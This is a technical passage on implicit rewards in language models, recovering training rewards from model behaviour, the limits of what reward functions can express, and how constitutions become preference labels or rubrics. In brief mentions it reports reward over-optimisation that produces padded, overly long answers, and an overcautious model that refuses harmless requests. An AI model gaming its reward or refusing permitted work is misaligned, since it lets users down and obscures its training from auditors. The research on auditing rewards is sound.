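The equivalence theorems become simple here because the prompt is the starting state, the response is the only action, and the episode then ends. Successor redistribution changes nothing, because the response determines the next state. Potential shaping can only subtract a number Φ(x) from the reward of every response to a prompt x, because the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. Two rewards therefore rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by a shift for each prompt and a positive factor shared by all prompts.

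Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues treat rewards as equivalent only if they differ by a shift, because the penalty makes the scale of the reward matter. Doubling both rewards in the example while keeping β at 1 changes the optimal probabilities to 0.881 and 0.119. An observer who knows β can therefore learn more from the trained model than from the policy ordering.

Canonicalisation only has to subtract each prompt's average reward over the reference model's responses, as with ordinary reward models. The true rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.5 and −0.5. The implicit rewards average −0.120, and subtracting this average also gives 0.5 and −0.5. A STARC distance can therefore compare a chatbot's implicit reward with a reward model, or with another chatbot's implicit reward.

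The subtraction matters because implicit rewards are already normalised in a way that STARC doesn't allow. DPO picks the member of each equivalence class for which Z(x) = 1, and this choice isn't linear in the reward. For example, suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives two responses equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 0 then give implicit rewards of 0.380 and −0.620, but doubling the rewards to 2 and 0 gives 0.566 and −1.434, not 0.760 and −1.240.

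The level of an implicit reward can also mislead. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average implicit reward over the reference model's responses is −β × D(π_ref, π), which is negative once training changes the model's distribution over responses. Developers commonly train the reference model on the preferred responses, so the average implicit reward of those responses has to fall. This explains why DPO often makes them less likely along with the rejected ones. A negative implicit reward doesn't show that the model has learned to avoid a response, because only differences between responses to the same prompt are informative.

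### When the implicit reward is the training reward

If a language model and a reference model both give every response a positive probability, the language model has an implicit reward relative to the reference model, even if nobody trained it on a reward. Finding an implicit reward is therefore no evidence that the model pursues anything. The implicit reward equals the training reward, up to a constant for each prompt, only if the optimisation was exact, the reference model and β match those used in training, and every response has enough probability.

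If training stops early, the implicit reward understates the training reward. If the model in the example has only reached probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, the implicit difference is 0.49 instead of 1. A uniform shortfall wouldn't change how policies rank, but training usually gets further on some prompts than on others, which distorts the relative importance of prompts.

A wrong reference model can do more damage. If an auditor assumes reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when they were really 0.5 and 0.5, the implicit rewards become −0.090 and 0.296, and the worse response now looks better. Training in several stages creates a related problem. If a developer trains on a reward r₁ with penalty β₁, and then on r₂ with penalty β₂ and the first stage's result as the reference, exact optimisation gives

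log(π₂/π₀) = r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ + a number that depends only on the prompt

where π₀ is the original model and π₂ the final one. Without the model from between the stages, an auditor can recover this weighted sum but can't separate its parts.

A wrong β changes only the unit, provided the developer used the same β throughout, so the implicit reward still ranks policies correctly.

The last condition is about coverage. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal trained model does too, whatever the reward, so that reward can't be recovered from the trained model. Language models rarely give exactly zero, but tiny probabilities cause nearly the same problem. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a billion and a reward 10 higher than all the others. At β = 1, the optimal model would produce it about once in 45,000 samples. Training on sampled responses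 may never include it, and its final probability will then depend on how the model generalises from other responses. Its implicit reward is then about as trustworthy as a reward learned for a part of the maze that no agent visited.

### Rewards for single tokens

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each token. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is certain, since it is just the longer text. There is no discounting. The optimal policy satisfies

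π\*(a | s) = exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))/β)

A language model already has this form, because it computes a number called a logit for every possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax. The logits, when suitably scaled, can therefore serve as a Q-function. The paper proves that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in this setting, so every language model is optimal for some token-by-token reward.

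As with any noisy policy, potential shaping remains open, because adding the same number to all the logits in a state changes the Q-function but not the model's behaviour. Using log-probabilities instead of raw logits removes the arbitrary number, and gives

β log(π\*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

The implicit reward of a token is its true reward after shaping with the optimal value function, V\*. It measures how much the token raises or lowers the total reward the model can expect.

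For example, suppose a response consists of "good" or "bad" followed by "day" or "night". The reference model picks each word with probability 0.5, and β is 1. The reward, given at the last word, is 1 for "good day" and 0 for any other response.

| Token | True reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0 | 0.263 |
| "bad" | 0 | −0.357 |
| "day" after "good" | 1 | 0.380 |
| "night" after "good" | 0 | −0.620 |
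| Either word after "bad" | 0 | 0 |

The totals are 0.643 for "good day" and −0.357 for everything else, which preserves the differences in reward between whole responses. But "good" has a positive implicit reward although its true reward is zero. A reward of 0.5 for "good", followed by 0.5 for "day" or −0.5 for "night", would produce exactly the same model. So we can't tell from token-level implicit rewards where in a response the training reward arrived.

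A language model's implicit rewards may help locate mistakes. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a summary of a post about a job offer and altered the job's salary and seniority. The implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model changed at the altered words but stayed nearly the same for most others. The researchers showed only a few examples and did not measure how often this works.

They also searched for responses with a high total probability under the trained model, which, according to the theory, is equivalent to searching for high penalised reward. Keeping five candidate texts at each step raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more candidates, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, as one would expect from over-optimising an imperfect reward.

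### Models trained only to predict text

A stronger version of this reading does not require preference training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 proof that ordinary next-token training yields an optimal Q-function for a form of inverse reinforcement learning. *LC-ERD* (2026) gives a version of the argument in which next-token training and the inverse reinforcement learning problem have the same solutions, so one can use the Bellman equation to compute a reward from the logits. Researchers call this reward endogenous.

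The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations, and for text from the internet, its conclusion depends mostly on this assumption. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should represent the misconception to predict text well, but nobody wants half of its answers to repeat the misconception as fact. An endogenous reward would score the misconception about as highly as the truth.

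The penalty also matters when training on such a reward. A policy that maximises only a language model's log-probabilities always picks the most probable token. In the two-response example, a model with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269 is optimal for the reward log π only if it also gets a bonus for randomness. Without the bonus, the best policy gives the first response every time. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on good writing, then used its log-probabilities as the reward for further training. This training pushed the writing towards predictable, formulaic text.

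The correction adds the log ratio between the fine-tuned model and the model before fine-tuning, with less weight on tokens that are already very likely. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 83.1 on a benchmark of long-form writing after fine-tuning, 84.5 after training on plain log-probabilities and 86.3 after training with the correction. On literature and arts, the scores were 63.1, 64.6 and 67.8. Plain log-probabilities therefore contained some useful signal, and comparison with a reference model added more. Other language models did the scoring, so these results show only that those models rated the outputs higher.

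### Do implicit rewards rank new responses correctly?

An implicit reward can fit the comparisons it learned from and still rank new responses badly. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, in which one layer added to a language model computes a score from the model's internal representation of the whole response. They trained both kinds from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), using the same comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows how often each kind ranked new pairs of responses correctly.

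| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

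Implicit rewards did worse than explicit reward models when the wording changed but the meaning stayed familiar, and as well or better when the subject changed. In a small experiment that isolated the effect of wording, both kinds of model learned to prefer a few responses that agreed with a statement over a few that disagreed. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit reward models were right every time, while the implicit ones did far worse than guessing and were right about 2% of the time.

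The reason lies in how training changes probabilities. Suppose the comparisons rank "Yes" above "No", and training adjusts only the final layer, which turns internal representations into logits. The difference between the two log-probabilities depends only on the weights for these two tokens, so training doesn't change the weights for "Sure" and "Nope". Their implicit rewards stay equal and can't rank them better than chance. An explicit reward model scores the internal representation, in which "Sure" probably lies close to "Yes", so it can rank this pair correctly. With longer responses, raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, so accuracy can fall below 50%.

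If "Yes" and "Sure" are equally good answers, an exactly optimal model would keep their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model. Real training shifts probability from one to the other, so the formula gives one a higher implicit reward even though they mean the same thing. Summing the probabilities of all responses with the same meaning before taking the log ratio would remove this effect, but listing those responses is practical only for short answers.

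Razin, Lin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit ones (98.0%), but never produced a correct route.

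Because the reward depends on ratios of probabilities, a model can give correct answers a higher reward while almost never producing them. At β = 1, giving correct answers a lead of 1 only requires multiplying their probability by about 2.7, so answers that started at one in a trillion will still almost never appear. A model's probabilities can therefore contain distinctions that an auditor who can only sample responses will miss.

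### Recovering a training reward from a model's responses

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews alignment methods as forms of inverse reinforcement learning that treat human data as the behaviour to explain. Other researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning to the trained model's behaviour and test whether they can recover a reward they already know.

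Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then fitted a new reward to score non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original one. The fitted reward separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%.

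Training fresh models on the recovered rewards reduced toxic output about as much as training on the true reward. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.7% with the true reward and to 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.2% with the true reward and to 22.3% with the recovered one.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the method recovered the true reward. The method received its examples already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so it could learn to detect toxicity without learning much about the reward. The recovered rewards also classified sentences better than the true reward did, which a faithful copy would not do. Different stages of the fitting produced at least eight rewards that classified about equally well but disagreed about how heavily to penalise toxic text or reward harmless text. Joselowitz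 and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among the candidates. But it also leaves unclear what the model's training actually rewarded, which is the familiar problem of partial identifiability.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid the sorting. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and several from the original model, then fit a reward to identify the trained model's response. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward is log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, so the method estimates the implicit reward, in units of β, from samples alone.

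They tested it on Llama-2-7B with five publicly available reward models as the true reward. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards ranked 83.8% to 87.8% of response pairs in the same order. Even with the right starting model and a single known stage of training, the recovered reward reversed about one pair in seven. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, and further data added little.

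Beigi and colleagues then retrained the original model on the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to those of the first trained model 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Running DPO with the first trained model's responses as the preferred ones did slightly better in a separate comparison, at 49.6% against 48.1%. The recovered reward is therefore good enough to reproduce the model under the same training conditions, but these results don't show that it would lead to the same behaviour under a weaker penalty or from a different starting model. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same policy.

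The purpose of recovering the reward is to find flaws in it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a few active features at a time, is used to split the reward's score into contributions from many separate features. For a model whose training had favoured long answers, 22 features stood out, corresponding to things like needless elaboration, restatement, caveats and padded lists. Penalising the suspicious features of an overcautious model cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. Finding such features takes roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so an auditor must already have some idea of what the training reward got wrong.

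## Which objectives cannot be written as a reward function?

Methods that infer a reward from behaviour or comparisons always return some reward function, even when the person behind the data wanted something that no reward function can express. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If the hypothesis is right, there are no goals that a reward function cannot express.

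Whether the hypothesis can be refuted depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a single deterministic policy, a reward function can always express it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that a reward of 1 for the action the policy picks and −1 for any other action makes that policy optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three richer kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. For each kind, it proves that there is a goal in some environment that no Markov reward function can express. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, like every reward function discussed so far.

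Subramani and colleagues define the expressive power of a form as the set of policy orderings it can produce in each environment. They use orderings because an ordering contains more information than a set of acceptable policies. One form can express a second if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering that the second can. A single ordering that the second can produce and the first can't, in a single environment, is therefore enough to show that the first can't express the second.

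### Two rooms and two buttons

Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller version has two rooms, each with a red and a green button. Pressing either button takes the agent to the other room, and the agent is equally likely to start in either. The goal is to press the same colour in both rooms. With γ = 0.5, the four deterministic policies have these occupancy measures:

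| Policy | Red, room 1 | Green, room 1 | Red, room 2 | Green, room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always green | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red in room 1, green in room 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Green in room 1, red in room 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rows for "always red" and "always green" add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the rows for the two mixed policies. The return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so the two pairs have the same total return under any reward. This means no reward can make both same-colour policies better than both mixed policies. Geometrically, the four policies are the corners of a square, with the same-colour policies at opposite corners, and a linear function can't be higher at both ends of one diagonal than at both ends of the other.

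Some goals cannot be written as a reward function only if the acceptable policies must all earn the same return. Suppose the designer objects only to "always green". A reward of 1 for each red press gives "always red" a return of 2, the mixed policies 1 each and "always green" 0, so every acceptable policy earns more than "always green". But any reward that gives the three acceptable policies the same return also gives that return to "always green".

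A designer can check whether a given goal can be written as a reward. Each policy's occupancy measure is fixed, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a linear programme can find a solution or show that there is none. Abel and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time. They also ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a goal may have a reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

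### Seventeen forms compared

Subramani and colleagues proved whether one form can express the other for all 289 ordered pairs of their 17 forms. Six forms have the same expressive power as another on the list, which leaves eleven distinct ones.

| Form | How it ranks policies | What else it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | None of the others |
| Long-run average | Average reward per step, in the limit | None of the others |
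| Temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true | None of the others |
| Reward machine | Like a Markov reward, but the reward also depends on a finite memory | Markov rewards |
| Regularised reward | Expected reward minus a cost that depends on the action probabilities | Markov rewards |
| Outer function | Any function of the expected return | Markov rewards |
| Trajectory function | Expected value of any number given to each whole trajectory | Markov rewards, long-run averages, temporal logic, reward machines |
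| Occupancy function | Any function of the occupancy measure | Everything above |
| Policy function | Any number given to each policy | Everything above |
| Occupancy ordering | Any ranking of occupancy measures | Everything above except policy functions |
| Policy ordering | Any ranking of policies | Everything |

Long-run averages, temporal logic, reward machines, regularised rewards and outer functions can each express an ordering that none of the other four can. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive forms, near the bottom of the table, are too hard to optimise in general, so no form is the obvious best choice.

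RLHF maximises a regularised reward, which includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model. This penalty is equivalent to a bonus for randomness plus a change to the reward of each response. In the earlier example with two responses, the best policy mixes them, and giving either one every time is worse. No Markov reward can produce this ranking, because expected reward is linear in the probability of each response, so always giving one of the two would score at least as well as the mixture. The objective that the chatbot's training maximises therefore cannot be written as a reward function, even though the reward model is one.

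Several reward functions can express more than a single one can only if they are combined in some way other than a fixed weighted sum. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that such a sum is just another reward. In the example with the buttons, let one reward be 1 for red in room 1 and −1 for red in room 2, and let another be its negative. If a policy is acceptable when both returns are at least −0.5, the two same-colour policies pass with returns of 0, and each mixed policy fails because one of its returns is −1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derive exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express goals that have several objectives, depend on risk, or are modal, meaning that they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

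### Equal power on paper

Some of the equivalences rely on freedom that no real system has. For instance, one of the 17 forms applies an arbitrary function to each trajectory's discounted return and then averages the results. Subramani and colleagues prove that this form is as powerful as a trajectory function, even though it receives only one number per trajectory, because the rewards can be chosen so that the return encodes the whole trajectory.

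If the transitions AA, AB, BA and BB in the running example have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and γ is 0.1, an agent that alternates between A and B has a return of 1.2121…, and the digits list its transitions in order. A function of those digits can then give the trajectory any score. But ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the score could not depend on transitions after roughly the sixteenth. The function's output may also change sharply between nearly equal returns, which would make it very hard to optimise.

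Similarly, a function of several expected returns can express the same objectives as an occupancy function, as long as there is one reward function for every possible transition. Each reward function gives 1 for its own transition and 0 for all others, so the list of expected returns is the occupancy measure. A grid with 100 squares and four moves would need 40,000 reward functions. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis with limits on precision, on the number of reward functions and on how irregular the functions may be.

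These results also assume that an agent's choice depends only on its current state. In a room with two buttons, one agent could toss a coin once and press the same button forever, while another tosses a coin before every press. Both have the same occupancy measure, but a reward machine that rewards repeating the last press gives the first agent a higher return. So if policies can depend on the past, orderings of occupancy measures can no longer express everything that reward machines can. The proofs that one form cannot express another all still hold.

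### Thresholds and strict priorities

Some objectives require only that a probability reach a threshold, and a Markov reward cannot always express them. Suppose an agent chooses once between two doors, and its policy is good if it picks the left door at least half the time and bad otherwise. Always picking left and tossing a fair coin are then equally good, and both are better than always picking right. Under a Markov reward, the return of the coin toss is the average of the returns for the two doors. If the coin toss and the left door have the same return, the right door must have it too, so the reward cannot rank always picking right below the other two policies.

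A reward machine, a temporal-logic formula or any other function of the trajectory fails for the same reason, since its value is still averaged over trajectories. An outer function works because it is applied after the averaging. For example, if the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0, the outer function can assign a score of 1 when the expected return is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

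A strict priority is harder still to express. Suppose a designer ranks policies by their probability of avoiding an injury and uses expected earnings only to break ties. If earnings can vary at every level of safety, no numerical score for policies can reproduce this ranking. Higher earnings would need a higher score, so the scores at each level of safety would span a range. These ranges couldn't overlap, since any gain in safety outweighs any difference in earnings. Each range would then contain a fraction that belongs to no other range, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of safety and only countably many fractions.

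Comparing pairs of numbers works, however. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity, they correspond to an ordered list of utilities, in which each utility matters only when all the earlier ones tie. Suppose one outcome is so bad that no chance of avoiding boredom, poverty or anything else makes up for the slightest risk of it. Shakerinava and colleagues show that the list then has just two utilities, one for safety and one for everything else. In their planning example, an agent passes up a large reward to reduce its risk of an accident. From another starting point, where both routes are equally risky, it takes the route with more reward.

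Designers often replace a strict priority with a large weight. If avoiding an injury is worth a million units of earnings, the agent will still accept a one-in-a-million risk of injury for slightly more than one unit. In a known, finite environment, a large enough weight gives the right optimal policies. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the weight only has to make the smallest nonzero difference in safety between them outweigh any difference in earnings. But how large the weight must be depends on the environment, and even a large enough weight misranks some stochastic policies.

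### Goals about the distant future

In the running example, one agent moves from A to B with probability 0.001 at each step and stays in B once it arrives. At first, it behaves almost exactly like an agent that always stays in A. The table compares both with an agent that moves to B immediately.

| Objective | Stay in A | Move with probability 0.001 | Move at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, with γ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.004 | 2 |
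| Long-run average of R1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal logic: "never enter B" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for the long-run average and the formula jump as soon as the chance of moving rises above zero, because an agent with any fixed chance of moving will almost certainly move eventually. A Markov reward with a discount rate below 1 can't produce such a jump, because late steps barely affect the score and a slight change in the policy barely changes the early ones. Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines have the same limitation, so giving the reward a finite memory doesn't help.

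The long-run average also doesn't depend on anything that happens early on. Two routes that lead to the same final loop get the same score, whatever the rewards along the way. A formula such as "eventually, take the upper route" can distinguish them, and so can a Markov reward.

When nothing is random, a policy either satisfies a temporal logic formula or doesn't, so a formula can sort policies into only two groups. No formula can therefore express R1's ranking of three policies, which puts moving to B and staying there first, alternating second, and staying in A last.

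### When preferences over time reduce to a reward

Several researchers have studied when the reward hypothesis holds. With finitely many possible trajectories, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee only a utility function over whole trajectories, so a Markov reward requires a further axiom about time.

One such axiom is memorylessness, in the version that Shakerinava and colleagues use. It requires that what has already happened never changes which future is better, except that some events may end the matter, so that nothing afterwards counts. Let u(τ) be the utility of a future τ, and u(e·τ) the utility of an event e followed by τ. If e doesn't end the matter, both functions rank all lotteries over futures in the same way, so they differ only by a positive factor and a constant:

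u(e·τ) = r(e) + m(e)u(τ)

The constant r(e) is the reward for the event. The factor m(e) discounts everything that follows, and it can differ between events.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore conclude that even preferences that satisfy these axioms may require a second signal for the multiplier, in addition to a reward. A plain sum of rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom. Pitis reached a similar result in 2019 from slightly different axioms, again with a discount that varies by transition.

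*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out to state the hypothesis's implicit requirements in full. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) summarises the result as showing that a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. When γ is the same for every event, this fifth axiom means that delaying two futures by the same event must multiply the difference between their utilities by γ, whatever the event is. The theorem covers agents that remember their whole history and see only part of their environment. It assumes that preferring one policy to another means preferring its outcomes from some point in time onwards.

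A varying discount factor can express some goals that a constant one can't. For "never enter B", the discount factor is 1 while the agent stays in A. Entering B gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0 from then on. The return is then minus the probability of ever entering B, which ranks policies exactly as the formula does, including the jump. However, this makes objectives harder to compare, because the equivalence theorems and distances described earlier assume a single constant discount factor.

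### Adding memory to the state

The goal of pressing the same colour in both rooms violates memorylessness, because the better choice in the second room is whichever colour was pressed in the first. If the state includes the colour of the last button, a reward of 1 for each press that matches it gives the same-colour policies a return of 1 and the mixed policies 0. A reward machine achieves the same result by keeping the memory inside the reward function.

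Temporal-logic goals can be handled in a similar way. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes the usual method, which translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress towards the goal, and combines the automaton's state with the environment's. The designer then has to choose when to reward the agent and by how much. According to Shao, earlier methods that guarantee an optimal policy need a lot of data, and it is unclear how to choose the settings on which their guarantees depend.

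Memory can also include a running total of past rewards. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues in which adding this total to the state allows goals like keeping the return within a given range.

In principle, the state could contain the agent's entire history, but then no state would ever recur, and the number of rewards to specify would grow exponentially with the length of the history. Including the history wouldn't help with the two doors either, because the threshold there applies to the probability of an outcome, and a record of one occasion doesn't contain that probability.

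### Are the exceptions reasonable?

Preferences that violate memorylessness are easy to defend. For example, whether someone has a reason to hand over a sum of money can depend on whether they borrowed it earlier. These preferences are also the ones that a better description of the state can fix.

Violations of independence are harder to justify. If raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 100% has no downside, it is hard to see why anyone who wants the outcome would be indifferent. A threshold often stands for a downside that the designer left out. Subramani and colleagues ask whether forms more powerful than trajectory functions offer much benefit if preferences ought to satisfy continuity and independence. The penalty in RLHF also violates independence, but it is meant to limit the damage from an imperfect reward model, so it needn't express what anybody ultimately wants.

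*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that minimum standards are a basic feature of living things. An animal dies if its temperature or water level goes outside certain limits, so the paper treats a drive as a criterion to satisfy, not a quantity to maximise, and concludes that independence fails. This conclusion doesn't follow from the limits alone. An agent that maximises its chance of staying within them satisfies independence, and a reward function can express its goal as a penalty for crossing them. Independence fails only if the agent treats any chance of survival above some fixed level as good enough.

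Two policies rarely carry exactly the same risk, so an agent that followed strict priorities literally would almost never consider its second priority. That may be why some algorithms for these problems allow a little slack in the first objective. Written constitutions that rank their principles face the same difficulty.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to the assumptions of completeness and continuity. A reward function can't express that two goals are incomparable (neither is better, and they aren't equally good) or that no amount of one makes up for a loss of the other. Completeness seems the less plausible assumption for people, who often can't say which of two very different lives or careers would be better.

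What a designer loses by using a reward anyway depends on the goal:

| Goal | Information a Markov reward discards |
|---|---|
| Same colour in both rooms, without memory | That the right choice in one room depends on the choice in the other |
| At least a 50% chance | The point beyond which a higher chance adds nothing |
| Strict priority | That no gain in the second objective makes up for a loss in the first |
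| Never entering B, with a constant discount | That a late failure is as bad as an early one |
| Long-run average | That delays don't matter |
| Incomparable goals | The difference between having no preference and being indifferent |

The fitted reward may not show the loss. Suppose a judge compares each same-colour policy with each mixed one and prefers the same-colour policy 90% of the time. As with cyclic preferences, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all the options the same score, just as it would if the judge didn't care which buttons the agent pressed.

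## What is lost when a constitution becomes preferences or rewards, and back again?

A constitution can contain much that a reward function can't express, including strict priorities and the reasons behind a rule. Developers usually convert the text into choices between responses or into scores before a model learns from it, and some of that content is lost. Researchers have also tried to convert choices back into principles, and found that quite different lists of principles can fit the same choices.

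### A text and its interpreter

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a weak poem. One possible reply is frank, and another is encouraging but vague. Honesty favours the first and warmth the second, but neither principle settles which matters more here. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "Be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". Nobody can settle every such conflict in advance, but the Model Spec addresses this one by asking the assistant to be polite without telling white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interest.

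The preferences that follow from a constitution depend on its interpreter, which may be a person, a language model or a voting rule. If the interpreter is fixed, each constitution yields one set of preferences, and we can ask which differences between constitutions disappear when those preferences replace the text.

OpenAI guides the interpreter mainly through its "chain of command". Every policy in the document and every instruction from a developer or user has an authority level, and the higher level takes precedence. A hard safety rule overrides a user's request for help with a bomb, but a user's request for a roast overrides a weaker default against abuse. Hints from the context can override some defaults, such as tone, while only an explicit instruction can override others, such as truthfulness.

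In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a basis for good judgement in cases that instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the five values frequently conflict and that the chain of command is fundamentally the same as before. The chain of command ranks instructions by their authority, which doesn't settle a conflict between two values at the same level.

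Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A text like Anthropic's probably requires more interpretation. One can check a single reply for a white lie, but that reply is weak evidence of good character.

### Choices by an AI judge

Anthropic introduced the best-known conversion from principles to preferences, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, a language model criticised and rewrote its own responses using written principles, then trained on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a language model compared two responses to each prompt against one principle drawn at random from the list. The probabilities it assigned to the two responses became the label for that pair. Anthropic fitted a preference model to these labels and used the preference model's scores as the reward for reinforcement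 learning.

The random draw removes any priority among the principles. Suppose the judge prefers the frank reply about the poem with probability 0.9 under a principle of honesty and 0.2 under a principle of kindness. If both principles are drawn equally often, the average label is 0.55, and the fitted scores of the two replies differ by only 0.2, compared with 2.2 under honesty alone. A developer who wants honesty to count for more can draw it three times as often as kindness, which raises the gap to about 1.0. This gives honesty more weight but does not give it precedence.

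Severity can also be lost, because fitting a reward model treats the judge's confidence as the size of the difference between two replies. If the judge is 99% sure that a misspelt reply is the worse one, the reward gap is 4.6. If it is only 80% sure that a reply contains dangerous medical advice, the gap is 1.4. The reward model then penalises the misspelling more heavily, even if the constitution treats spelling as trivial.

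When a constitution is converted into preference labels, an exception is preserved only if the data contain pairs to which it applies. The reasons behind the rules are lost, because a label records only which response won. This matters for documents that include reasons, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which separated direct instructions to the model from commentary in marked blocks. It opened with an overview of goals and trade-offs that OpenAI said should help resolve ambiguity. A judge can use that overview if given the whole document, but not if given only a single extracted principle.

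One might avoid the labels by putting the principles in the model's prompt. Mahajan and colleagues tried this by giving each language model its own stated ranking of 16 values and having it choose between actions in dilemmas. Many models' choices agreed with the ranking less than before, and the Claude models consistently got worse. The researchers cite earlier work in which the technique improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A ranking may be the wrong way to summarize a model's values, since models that were asked which of two values matters more, and allowed to answer "equal" or "depends", gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

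### Rubrics that add up to a reward

A more recent conversion goes directly to a reward. The developer attaches a rubric to each prompt, which is a list of criteria c₁, c₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …, and a language model checks the response y against each criterion. Its verdict V is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the reward as a weighted average:

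r(x, y) = (sum of wᵢV(x, y, cᵢ)) / (sum of wᵢ)

For a question about a patient's symptoms, a rubric might give a high weight to naming the right diagnosis, a high weight to recognising an emergency, and a low weight to mentioning the usual treatment. A rubric makes it much easier to see why a response got its score than a single overall verdict does.

Weights can reproduce a strict priority among single responses. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, any response that passes the first criterion scores higher than any response that fails it. But no expected reward can express a strict priority among policies. With the same weights, a policy that meets the first criterion 99% of the time and always meets the other two averages 0.99 of the maximum reward, while one that always meets the first and never the others averages 0.57. A strict priority would rank the second policy higher.

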